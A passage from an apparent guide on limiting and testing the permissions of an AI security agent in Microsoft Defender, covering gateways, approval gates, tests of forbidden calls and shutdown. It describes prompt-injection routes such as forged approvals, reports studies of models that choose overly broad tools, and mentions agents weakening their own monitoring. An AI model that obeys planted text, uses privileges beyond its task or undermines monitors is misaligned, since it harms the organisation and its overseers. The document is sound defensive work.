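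If the agent's software can't use the narrow permission, the company could use RBAC for Applications in Exchange to confine the agent to the mailbox that receives reports. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes this feature, which can stop an application's mail permissions from reaching every mailbox.

The entry in the log search row depends on what the logs contain, which the permission's name doesn't specify. The official description adds only that the permission lets an application run hunting queries, which are searches across security data. In Defender, those searches can cover email data as well as records from computers. The company should run test queries to find out which tables the agent can reach, including any from Sentinel.

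For file quarantine, Microsoft's *Stop and quarantine file API* excludes files that Microsoft has signed or that come from trusted publishers. This protects Windows and most commercial software. It probably doesn't protect a program that the company's own developers wrote, so the worst case for this row is that the ordering program gets quarantined.

### Microsoft's limits on isolation

Microsoft accepts up to 100 isolation calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. Under those limits, isolating all 6,000 endpoints would take roughly three to four hours, but the first 1,500 could go offline in 15 minutes.

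The team in the earlier worked row notices after 20 minutes and releases 120 computers an hour. Under Microsoft's limits, the agent isolates 1,500 computers in 15 minutes and must then wait, so they all stay offline for the remaining five minutes before anyone starts releasing them:

(1,500 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (1,500 × 5 ÷ 60) + (1,500² ÷ 240) ≈ 9,690 host-hours

That is more than the 6,200 in the original example, and the last computer comes back after 12.5 hours. The vendor's limit protects the vendor's own service from overload but is far too high to protect a company of this size, so the company relies on the gateway's limit of five an hour.

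If the call that isolates a computer is used on a device that doesn't run Defender, Defender contains the device instead. The gateway refuses such calls because those devices aren't on the company's list of ordinary workstations.

### Permissions that bundle several powers

Microsoft's Machine.Isolate permission allows both isolating computers and releasing them from isolation, so the gateway in this example forwards isolation requests and rejects release requests.

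The 30-minute timer should also end only the isolations that the agent started. If the agent asked to isolate a computer that an analyst had already isolated, a poorly designed gateway might start a timer and release the computer half an hour later.

User.EnableDisableAccount.All has a similar flaw, since its holder can reopen the account of someone who left last year. A SOC may only want the agent to make someone choose a new password at their next sign-in, but the password permission also lets its holder set the password. Requiring a change is a weak defence on its own, because a thief who has the old password might sign in first.

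According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions for User Accounts Enable Granular Management* (2025), an application working without a signed-in user can change some passwords without the extra administrator role that a person would need. The article's example doesn't identify the account as an administrator's, so the company should test whether the agent can reset administrators' passwords. Until it has, it should assume that the agent could reset the passwords of the most powerful accounts.

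The most awkward bundle is a Defender role permission called "Response (manage)". Microsoft says it lets the holder take response actions, approve or dismiss pending remediation actions, and manage the lists of what automation blocks and allows. The company wants its agent to take response actions, but not to approve actions that Defender is holding for human approval or add an attacker's program to the allowed list.

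The company has several options:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the whole bundle | Quick to set up | The agent may be able to approve actions meant for a person |
| Grant separate application permissions, such as Machine.Isolate | Leaves out approvals | Covers the whole company unless something else limits it |
| Give the gateway the bundle and let the agent request only isolation | Keeps Defender's own limits on which devices an account can reach | The gateway holds dangerous powers and becomes a target |
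| Refuse the bundle and have an analyst carry out the agent's suggestions | Needs no new software | Slow at night |

Administrators can divide computers into device groups in Defender and restrict an account to some of them. Microsoft mentions this restriction only for calls made with a user's credentials, and such calls also need a role permission called "Active remediation actions". Microsoft's *Create and manage roles for role-based access control* shows that this older permission also bundles response actions, approvals and allowed lists. A company that wants Defender to enforce its device groups therefore has to accept the bundle. If it chooses the narrower permission instead, it has to enforce the groups itself.

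The sample company takes the narrower permission and puts its list of ordinary workstations in the gateway. If the gateway failed, an intruder could isolate or release computers but could not approve Defender's pending actions. A company that couldn't build or maintain a gateway would do better to refuse the bundle and keep an analyst on call.

Official descriptions can also be wrong about what a bundle allows. In *Can't find correct RBAC permissions to approve AIR actions*, a Microsoft forum post, RSKadish reports that "Response (manage)" did not allow approval of pending email deletions, despite its description. Only the Security Administrator role in Entra worked, and a reply confirmed that this case required it. Here the permission allowed less than described, but a company shouldn't rely on that restriction, since Microsoft could remove it. Trying every permission in a test environment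 would reveal which ones allow more or less than described.

The permission name in the row for excluding folders is uncertain. Microsoft's older roles put folder exclusions for automation under a permission for managing security settings, which also covered suppressing alerts and removing devices from Defender. New customers have not had those roles since February 2025, and the description of the newer "Core security settings" permission doesn't mention exclusions. The other likely place for exclusions is "Detection tuning". The company refuses both permissions, so its decision is safe whichever one covers exclusions.

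Vendors sometimes split a broad permission into narrower ones. In August 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros reported two new permissions, one for creating user accounts and another for updating them but not creating or deleting them. A third, for registering new applications, appeared in Microsoft's documentation before it was available in the writer's organisation. Whoever maintains the matrix therefore has to check which permissions the company can actually assign, and a row marked "never grant" may be worth reconsidering when a narrower permission becomes available.

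### Rows on which competent teams would differ

The sample matrix lets the agent isolate workstations without approval because each isolation ends after 30 minutes. That assumes the release command reaches the workstation. Microsoft warns that an isolated device behind a full VPN tunnel, which sends all its traffic through the company's network, can't reach Defender's cloud service. If 900 of the company's laptops connect this way, a half-hour isolation could last until a technician reached the laptop, perhaps in an employee's home in another city. The company could route Defender's traffic outside the tunnel, as Microsoft recommends, or require approval to isolate those laptops.

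**Closing alerts.** This Moderate residual rating is the most generous in the matrix, because a low-severity alert can be the only sign of a serious intrusion. A stricter team would let the agent only recommend closures and have an analyst judge each alert before seeing the recommendation. Bono's trial supports the stricter approach, since seeing the agent's verdict made analysts more likely to miss phishing emails it had wrongly called safe.

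The decision could change depending on how many alerts the SOC never reads. If analysts already read every alert, the agent saves them some time but adds a risk. If 300 low-severity alerts a day go unread, an agent that sorts them may find attacks the analysts would have missed, and wrongly closing an alert does less harm because nobody would have read it anyway.

**Running scripts.** Many analysts would want this permission because scripts collect evidence that ordinary log searches miss. According to Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device*, Machine.LiveResponse covers putting a file on a computer, running a script there and fetching a file from it. Microsoft limits these requests to ten a minute and 50 sessions at once, but a single script on a domain controller could still expose every password.

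The decision could change if the company kept a small library of approved scripts. Microsoft requires a separate permission, Library.Manage, to upload scripts, so the company can withhold it from the agent. If the library held six scripts that only collected evidence, and nothing the agent typed could alter what they did, an approver could check a request to run one on a named laptop. The gateway would also have to block the commands for putting and fetching files. If the library also contained the IT department's repair scripts, the company should keep the row at "never grant".

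**Disabling accounts.** The argument here is about whether ending a thief's sessions is enough. It works well if signing in again requires something the thief lacks, such as a physical security key. If it requires only a password, the thief can be back within a minute.

A company in the second position might let the agent disable a few ordinary accounts at night without approval. The rating would still be Moderate, as in the payday example, so a named manager would have to accept the risk. Requiring security keys would be better, because revoking sessions would then provide most of the protection that disabling accounts does.

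**Purging mail.** Kapoor would record the exact search used for a bulk purge, the number of mailboxes and messages affected, and any duty to retain them. Those details also make a good approval request. Even an approver who knows nothing about the attack can see that a search for "invoice" that matches 60,000 messages is wrong.

The decision depends mainly on whether the company has to preserve its mail. A law firm or a company in a lawsuit might refuse the permission and have its records staff handle each deletion. A small retailer with no such duty and a tested way to restore deleted messages might let the agent remove a message from up to 20 mailboxes if the system notified every recipient. Defender's role permission for email actions covers everything from moving a message to junk to deleting it permanently, so the retailer would also need its gateway to allow only recoverable actions.

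Blocking addresses is less contentious. D3 Security's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists both Ti.ReadWrite and Ti.ReadWrite.All for adding a blocked item, so the company should first test whether Ti.ReadWrite is sufficient and whether it stops the agent from editing entries that analysts made. The gateway should also refuse to block the addresses of important business partners, which *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* recommends keeping in a list.

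### A hospital or a factory

In the office company, the agent can isolate a workstation without approval because at worst a few people can't work for half an hour. In a hospital, the same model of computer might show a nurse which drugs a patient is allergic to. In a factory, an operator might use it to watch the pressure in a tank. If the agent isolates that computer, the machinery may keep running while the operator can't monitor it.

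Loss of life always rates High, and isolating one computer may be enough to kill someone, so limiting isolation to five computers an hour can't bring the residual rating down to Low. The 30-minute timer doesn't help much either, since a patient can be harmed in less time.

The affected rows would change roughly as follows:

| Permission | Office company | Hospital or factory |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate computers | Grant for ordinary workstations | Grant only for listed office computers; elsewhere, approval from an analyst and from someone on the ward or production line |
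| Quarantine files | Grant on ordinary workstations | Grant only on listed office computers |
| Block addresses | Approval from an analyst | Approval, after checking with whoever runs the clinical or production system |
| Revoke sessions | Grant for ordinary staff | Grant for office staff; approval for anyone treating patients or running machinery |
| Disable accounts | Approval from an analyst | Approval, after confirming that a colleague can take over the person's work |

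The choice between listing devices the agent may not isolate and listing those it may matters more in a hospital than in an office. The do-not-isolate list and production tags in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* depend on the hospital recording every new device promptly. If 30 devices arrive each month and each takes two weeks to reach the inventory, about 15 are missing from it at any time, and the agent could treat them as ordinary devices. A list of office computers that the agent may isolate fails more safely, because the agent leaves any device missing from the list for a person to handle.

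Devices that don't run Defender need particular attention, since many medical devices and machine controllers can't run ordinary security software. If Defender contained an infusion pump, the pump might keep working but lose its connection to the system that alerts the nurses' station. The gateway should keep refusing containment requests, and staff who know the device should decide what to do.

Defender can also isolate a computer selectively, cutting off only a limited set of applications. A hospital might use this to keep the patient record program connected while blocking others. It should first test this on every type of ward computer, because a program may depend on another that nobody thought to leave connected.

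Requiring approval is also dangerous in these places, because ransomware can spread during the wait and delay treatment or stop a production line that needs working computers to run safely. The hospital can shorten the wait by settling in advance which connections staff may cut and how each ward will work without them. For example, the on-call analyst and the senior nurse might agree to disconnect the office network from the clinical one while the wards switch to printed drug charts. While staff decide, the agent can gather evidence for them and isolate infected office computers.

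## How are the limits enforced and checked?

A matrix doesn't limit an agent unless something outside the agent enforces it. A company can put a limit in the credential, in the security tool's own settings, in a gateway between the agent and the tool, or in the agent's instructions. The table shows which limits still hold when planted text misleads the agent, and which hold when someone steals the credential that the security tool accepts.

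| Where the limit sits | Example | If text misleads the agent | If a thief steals the tool's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | It carries no right to wipe devices | Holds | Holds |
| Tool's settings | The tool refuses to isolate listed servers | Holds, unless the agent can edit the settings | Holds, unless the credential can edit the settings |
| Gateway | It forwards only five isolations an hour | Holds, if the agent has no other route to the tool | Fails, because the thief calls the tool directly |
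| Instructions | The prompt forbids more than five isolations an hour | May fail | Fails |

Limits in the credential, the tool or the gateway, which the agent can't change, can lower a residual rating, but instructions can't. The same distinction applies to approval gates. If an agent's credential works without approval and only its prompt tells it to ask, a misled agent can act without asking.

### When a thief has the credential

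In the sample company, the agent signs in to the gateway with one credential, and the gateway signs in to Microsoft's services with another. Someone who steals the agent's credential can make only the requests the agent could make, so they can isolate five ordinary workstations an hour. Someone who steals the gateway's credential can call Defender directly. They could then isolate 1,500 of the company's 6,000 endpoints in 15 minutes under Microsoft's own limits, or release computers that analysts had isolated.

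The row for isolating workstations should therefore show two residual ratings: Low if text misleads the agent, and High if someone steals the gateway's credential. The company can still let the agent isolate workstations, since a SOAR platform holding the same credential would create the same danger without any agent. But the company needs to protect the gateway to the level that the High rating calls for.

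Making credentials expire quickly limits slow harm, such as someone reading mail for weeks, more than fast harm, such as isolating computers. At 100 isolations a minute, a thief with a five-minute token can still isolate 500 computers. For isolation, it would help more if the tool accepted the credential only from the gateway's network address or had its own list of servers to protect.

In July 2026, Microsoft recommended that each tool check the caller's role and scope on every call instead of trusting the program that coordinates the agent's work, because any tool that skips the check becomes the weak point.

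### A separate identity for each workflow

The sample company's agent investigates alerts, contains attacks and cleans up phishing mail. If it uses one identity for all three tasks, an instruction planted in a reported email could make it isolate computers, which cleaning up mail never requires.

Zeltser, who devised the Security Autonomy Matrix, advises giving an agent a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions that the workflow's row grants. If the agent had a single identity, the most permissive row would set the limits for all its work. The agent also shouldn't choose which identity it uses. In the sample company, ordinary code in the gateway could choose the identity based on the event that started the work. For example, a reported email would open a session that can't isolate anything.

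Text can still pass between sessions. A planted instruction might cause the agent to write a note on an alert, and the session that handles containment might then read the note and act on it. Zeltser's rule is that an agent may not use another agent to do something it couldn't do itself, but separate identities alone don't enforce this. The gateway could help by forwarding a request to isolate a computer only when the EDR software has raised its own alert about that computer.

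Some products can't separate workflows in this way. For these, Zeltser advises running the agent at the strictest level that any row sets for each class of action, and lowering the other rows to match. The company loses some speed, but the matrix stays accurate.

Microsoft also wants each agent to have its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. It advises keeping the identity stable and making any extra rights temporary. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. If several agents share one secret, nobody can tell which agent acted, and it takes longer to revoke one agent's access.

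### Why instructions are not enough

An agent can use broader rights than it needs even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job alone. Three had narrow rights, and three had broader rights than the task required. The first call to a narrow tool returned a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but a second call would have worked.

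Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each used a broad tool unnecessarily in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9 per cent. Tool faults made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one in 35 others after trying two narrow tools. Security tools may well time out during a large attack, so an agent in a SOC could also switch to a broad tool when a mistake would do the most harm.

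The researchers also tried telling three Qwen models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before using a broad one. This helped, but the effect weakened after repeated faults. Further training worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent. General safety training made two other models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of broad tools, which fell slightly in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other.

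Instructions are still worth writing. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents protected in several ways. A safety policy in the system prompt did better than either of the two external filters in all six comparisons, and in one set-up it cut the share of successful attacks from 49.2 to 38.7 per cent. But a limit that more than a third of attacks get past can't justify a lower residual rating.

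### Limits that change during a task

An agent keeps an ordinary permission even when its current task doesn't need it. Researchers have built several systems that narrow what the agent can do as it works.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide tools until the agent needs them. Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, keeps a description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. At each step it works out a route to the goal and considers only the tools that come next on that route. It then shows tool i to the agent only if:

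riskᵢ = Low, or αᵢ ⊆ s

Here αᵢ is the set of authorisations the tool requires, and s is everything the system has established so far. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. In a SOC, the tool for isolating a server could stay hidden until the approval gate has recorded a person's consent.

Iyer and Babu tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, with 240 attacks on each. The attacks were instructions planted in emails and files. When the system showed the next useful tool without considering risk, every model made the dangerous call in 25 per cent of trials. With the risk check, no model made the dangerous call in any trial.

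These results are so uniform because a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25 per cent figure is also exactly the share of tasks into which the researchers had built a dangerous shortcut. The experiment therefore confirms that the gate works as designed, but it doesn't estimate how many real attacks a company would stop with it.

The system failed when planted text could forge an authorisation, and the rate of dangerous calls returned to 25 per cent. In a SOC, a ticket comment reading "approved by the duty manager" must therefore never count as approval. Only the approval gate should be able to record an approval. The system also doesn't check the details of an authorised call, so an agent with approval to isolate one server could be misled into isolating another. To prevent this, the gateway has to compare the server in the call with the server in the approval.

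Ji and colleagues, whose definition of privilege escalation helped with rating permissions, built SEAgent, which tracks how information passes between tools and agents. It labels each tool's sensitivity as low, moderate or high, using levels adapted from FIPS 199. Once an agent has read unfiltered outside text, one rule stops it from using any tool of moderate or high sensitivity to change or run something. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0 per cent of the time with SEAgent.

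That rule would stop a security agent from containing almost anything, because its investigations start with outside text. SEAgent can ask a person instead of blocking the action, which would turn the rule into an approval gate. When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. A SOC would also want to change that default, since a matrix should deny any permission it doesn't list.

Lin and colleagues' SafeHarness system sorts tools into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Each tool needs a token that expires after a set time and a set number of uses. If the system confirms an attack, it restores an earlier saved state and removes the destructive tools. After further attacks, it removes the network tools and then the rest, until the agent can only read. It returns the tools one tier at a time after a run of safe actions, for example five.

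An attacker who knew this could plant text that led the agent through five harmless searches before trying again. Taking tools away also depends on detecting the attack, partly through another language model's judgement, so a SOC shouldn't count it towards a residual rating, but it can count a fixed limit on the number of uses.

### What the limits cost in completed tasks

The four studies measured different things, so their figures don't show which system is best.

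| Study | Tests | Unsafe behaviour | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 11 models, 544 simulated tasks | Broad tools used unnecessarily in under 10 to 64.9 per cent of tasks | Not measured on tool tasks; after training, models kept at least 95.8 per cent of their scores on general tests |
| Iyer and Babu | Seven models, 240 attacks on each | Dangerous calls fell from 25 per cent to none | None at the recommended setting |
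| Ji and colleagues | Two collections of simulated attacks | On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 39 per cent to none | Accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74 to 50 per cent with the memory component on |
| Lin and colleagues | One model in two modes, 200 tasks, five types of attack | Successful attacks fell from 39–62 per cent to 20–38 per cent | About one percentage point or less in most set-ups, but up to nine with several agents |

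Iyer and Babu's result depends on a setting for how strongly the system avoids risky routes. When they set it too low, the system kept choosing short routes through dangerous tools and then withheld those tools. At that setting, 11 per cent of tasks failed. At the recommended setting, every task succeeded, but the models processed about 17 per cent more text.

SEAgent's worst result, a loss of accuracy on tasks with two tools, matters for a SOC because looking something up and then acting on it takes two tools. The loss occurred with a memory component that decides which earlier information the agent can see. Without it, on a reworked version of the same tasks, two-tool accuracy fell less, from 79 to 71 per cent. In both versions, accuracy rose by 2 to 11 percentage points on tasks with one tool or with three or more.

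Lin and colleagues attribute the fall with several agents, from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent in one mode, to the system blocking unsafe work. Under attack, the share of tasks that agents completed safely did rise, from 48.1 to 59.4 per cent. But in a SOC, the system might wrongly block the isolation of an infected server.

None of the four studies set out to test an agent that investigates alerts and contains attacks. Yang and colleagues came closest, with infrastructure tasks that include security operations along with cloud and software maintenance. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool unnecessarily in 14.3 per cent of those tasks, compared with just under 10 per cent of all tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 46.4 per cent of the infrastructure tasks. A company that wants one of these systems should first try it on its own past incidents and count both the attacks it stops and the correct containment actions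 it blocks.

### Trying the forbidden calls

CISA lists regular security assessments among the main recommendations of the six agencies' guidance on agents. The most direct way to assess a matrix is to attempt the calls it forbids. A tester should send these calls from an ordinary script that uses the agent's credential. If the tester instead asks the agent to make a forbidden call and the agent declines, the test doesn't show whether the tool would have blocked the call.

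For the sample company's isolation row, the tests might look like this:

| Attempt | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate six workstations at the same moment | Five succeed | The gateway updates its count too late |
| Isolate a sign-in server without approval | Refused | The server is missing from a list |
| Get approval for one server, then isolate another | Refused | The approval isn't tied to a target |
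| Use the same approval twice | The second call fails | Approvals don't expire after use |
| Release a computer | Refused | The gateway forwards the whole permission |
| Call Defender without going through the gateway | Refused | The agent can reach a working credential |
| Add a server to the list of ordinary workstations | Refused | The agent can edit its own limits |

The tester should also make a few calls that ought to succeed, because if the network is down, every forbidden call fails and the limits appear to work. For the same reason, someone should check the logs to confirm that the intended limit caused each refusal.

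A test environment protects the company if a test goes wrong, but its settings may differ from those in the live system. Some tests are safe to run in both. For example, the company could add a spare laptop to the live list of critical servers and then try to isolate it. If the limit fails, only the spare laptop goes offline.

### Comparing the matrix with the real permissions

Permissions drift from the matrix without anyone deciding they should. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a role with broad read access because that is quick to set up. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds a role that allows more changes than intended, and nobody revisits the decision.

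A script can catch this by comparing two lists. As before, F is the set of permissions the agent may use freely, and A is the set that needs approval. Let E be the set of permissions the agent's credentials really carry, including any that come from groups and bundled roles. Then:

excess = E − (F ∪ A)

missing = (F ∪ A) − E

Every permission in the excess list needs an explanation. Either somebody granted it by mistake, or the vendor bundles it with a permission the agent needs and the gateway has to block it. In the sample company, the right to release computers would appear in the list every time. The script should link each expected entry to the test that shows the gateway blocks it, and report any entry without a test. A missing permission does less harm, but it may cause the agent to fail during an attack.

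How often the script runs determines how long a mistake can last. An accidental grant lasts about a day before someone hears of it if the comparison is daily, but could last three months if the review is quarterly.

Saved exceptions can also cause drift. When SEAgent asks a person about an action, the person can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent rule. A tired analyst could change the company's policy with one click, and the new rule would not appear in the agent's list of permissions. The comparison should cover saved exceptions too, or the company should remove the "always allow" option.

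### Rehearsing the undo step

The worked isolation row assumed the team could release 120 computers an hour. The company can check this by isolating 20 spare computers and timing the team from the first report until the last one is working again. The time should include finding the right person, signing in and checking each computer for infection.

Suppose the team manages only 60 an hour. With 1,200 computers isolated over 20 minutes, the outage becomes:

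(1,200 × 1/3 ÷ 2) + (1,200² ÷ 120) = 12,200 host-hours

That is almost double the original 6,200, and the last computer comes back after 20 hours instead of 10. A real outage would probably go worse, because people would get tired, which doesn't happen in a rehearsal with 20 computers.

The rehearsal should include at least one laptop connected through the company's VPN, since the release command may not reach it. The team should also run the whole exercise without the normal sign-in system, using only the break-glass account and the emergency laptop. This could reveal, for example, that the account's password is in a mailbox nobody can open.

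### After a product or model change

If a vendor's product update adds an operation to an existing permission, the agent gets access to it automatically, and the permission's inherent rating may immediately be out of date. After an update, the team should list the permission's operations again, rate any new ones and retest the forbidden calls.

Changing the agent's model doesn't change the inherent rating, but a more capable model may find a route from one permission to another that the team missed, so the team should check for such routes again. Yang and colleagues' results also show how much models differ in their choice of tools. Zeltser would reopen the decision about how independently the agent may act, because the agent earned its record with the old model. Until the agent has a record with the new model, the company could require approval for actions it used to take alone.

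A scheduled review helps catch changes that are easier to miss, such as connecting the agent to a new source of outside text. In Zeltser's scheme, each row has an expiry date, and if nobody renews it, a person must approve everything the agent used to do alone. This gives the owner a reason to renew on time. But if a SOC relies on automatic isolation at night, the row should expire on a weekday morning, when somebody is there to deal with it.

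Zeltser suggests five measures of whether a company is keeping its matrix up to date:

| Metric | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Overdue renewals | Permissions continue although nobody has confirmed them |
| Time from a trigger to an enforced change | The company is slow to decide, or slow to change the tools afterwards |
| Renewals without evidence | Owners approve rows without looking at what the agent has done |
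| Differences between recorded and enforced permissions | The matrix no longer describes the agent |
| Incidents traced to a permission the company granted | A rating was wrong, a safeguard failed, or a harm that the company had accepted happened |

Zeltser separately measures the time taken to decide on a change and the time from that decision to its enforcement. Suppose two wrong isolations should bring back the approval requirement. If the manager decides to restore it the next morning but an engineer doesn't change the gateway until three weeks later, the agent will have acted alone for three weeks after losing permission to do so.

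The comparison of recorded and enforced permissions is probably the most useful of the five, because it checks the tools themselves. A company could do well on renewals even if its matrix was wrong from the start. A low incident count is also weak evidence, since an attacker may not have tried yet.

### Stopping the agent

A SOC also needs a way to stop an agent that is already doing harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) divides managing such incidents into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Its ten voluntary practices include shutting down undesired activity, keeping evidence, and verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. They also include checking and securing the monitors themselves, which is necessary because agents can weaken their own monitoring, as the two OpenAI agents did.

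*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which it calls super intelligence (SI) agents, though it says the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. It focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, whereas a SOC's agent is usually a finished product.

The agencies also define an incident narrowly, as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This excludes cases where an agent follows a planted instruction, which are a SOC's main worry. The distinction may help investigators later, but an analyst who sees computers going offline at 2 a.m. can't tell whether an attacker instructed the agent, and should stop it in either case.

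Closing the agent's program may not be enough, because the tools may still be processing requests they have already accepted, and a copied credential would still work. Microsoft recommends a fast shutdown that invalidates the agent's credentials and tokens, and advises companies to practise it. The company should also time the shutdown. If it takes ten minutes, an agent limited by the gateway can isolate five more workstations, while someone with the gateway's credential could isolate 1,000 at Microsoft's limit of 100 a minute.

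Shutting down the agent must not disable the safeguards that undo its work. In the sample company, the gateway releases each isolated workstation after 30 minutes. If an analyst stops the agent by switching off the gateway, the timers stop too, and the workstations stay offline until somebody releases them. The stop control should block new requests from the agent while letting the gateway finish its releases. If the gateway is compromised, the team has to cut it off completely and release the workstations by hand, so the team should rehearse that as well.

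Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, since a mistaken stop usually only slows the work. An attacker might provoke a stop to remove the agent, so analysts need to be able to contain an attack without it. Restarting it requires more care, and the team should first save the text the agent read, the calls it made and the tools' own logs. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's responses is useless for an investigation, and recommends also recording the identity and role behind each call, what the call changed and whom the agent was acting for.

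The team should then find the text or fault that caused the harm, fix the limit that failed and retest the forbidden calls. If the team restarts the agent with the same alert still in the queue, the agent will read the planted instruction again.
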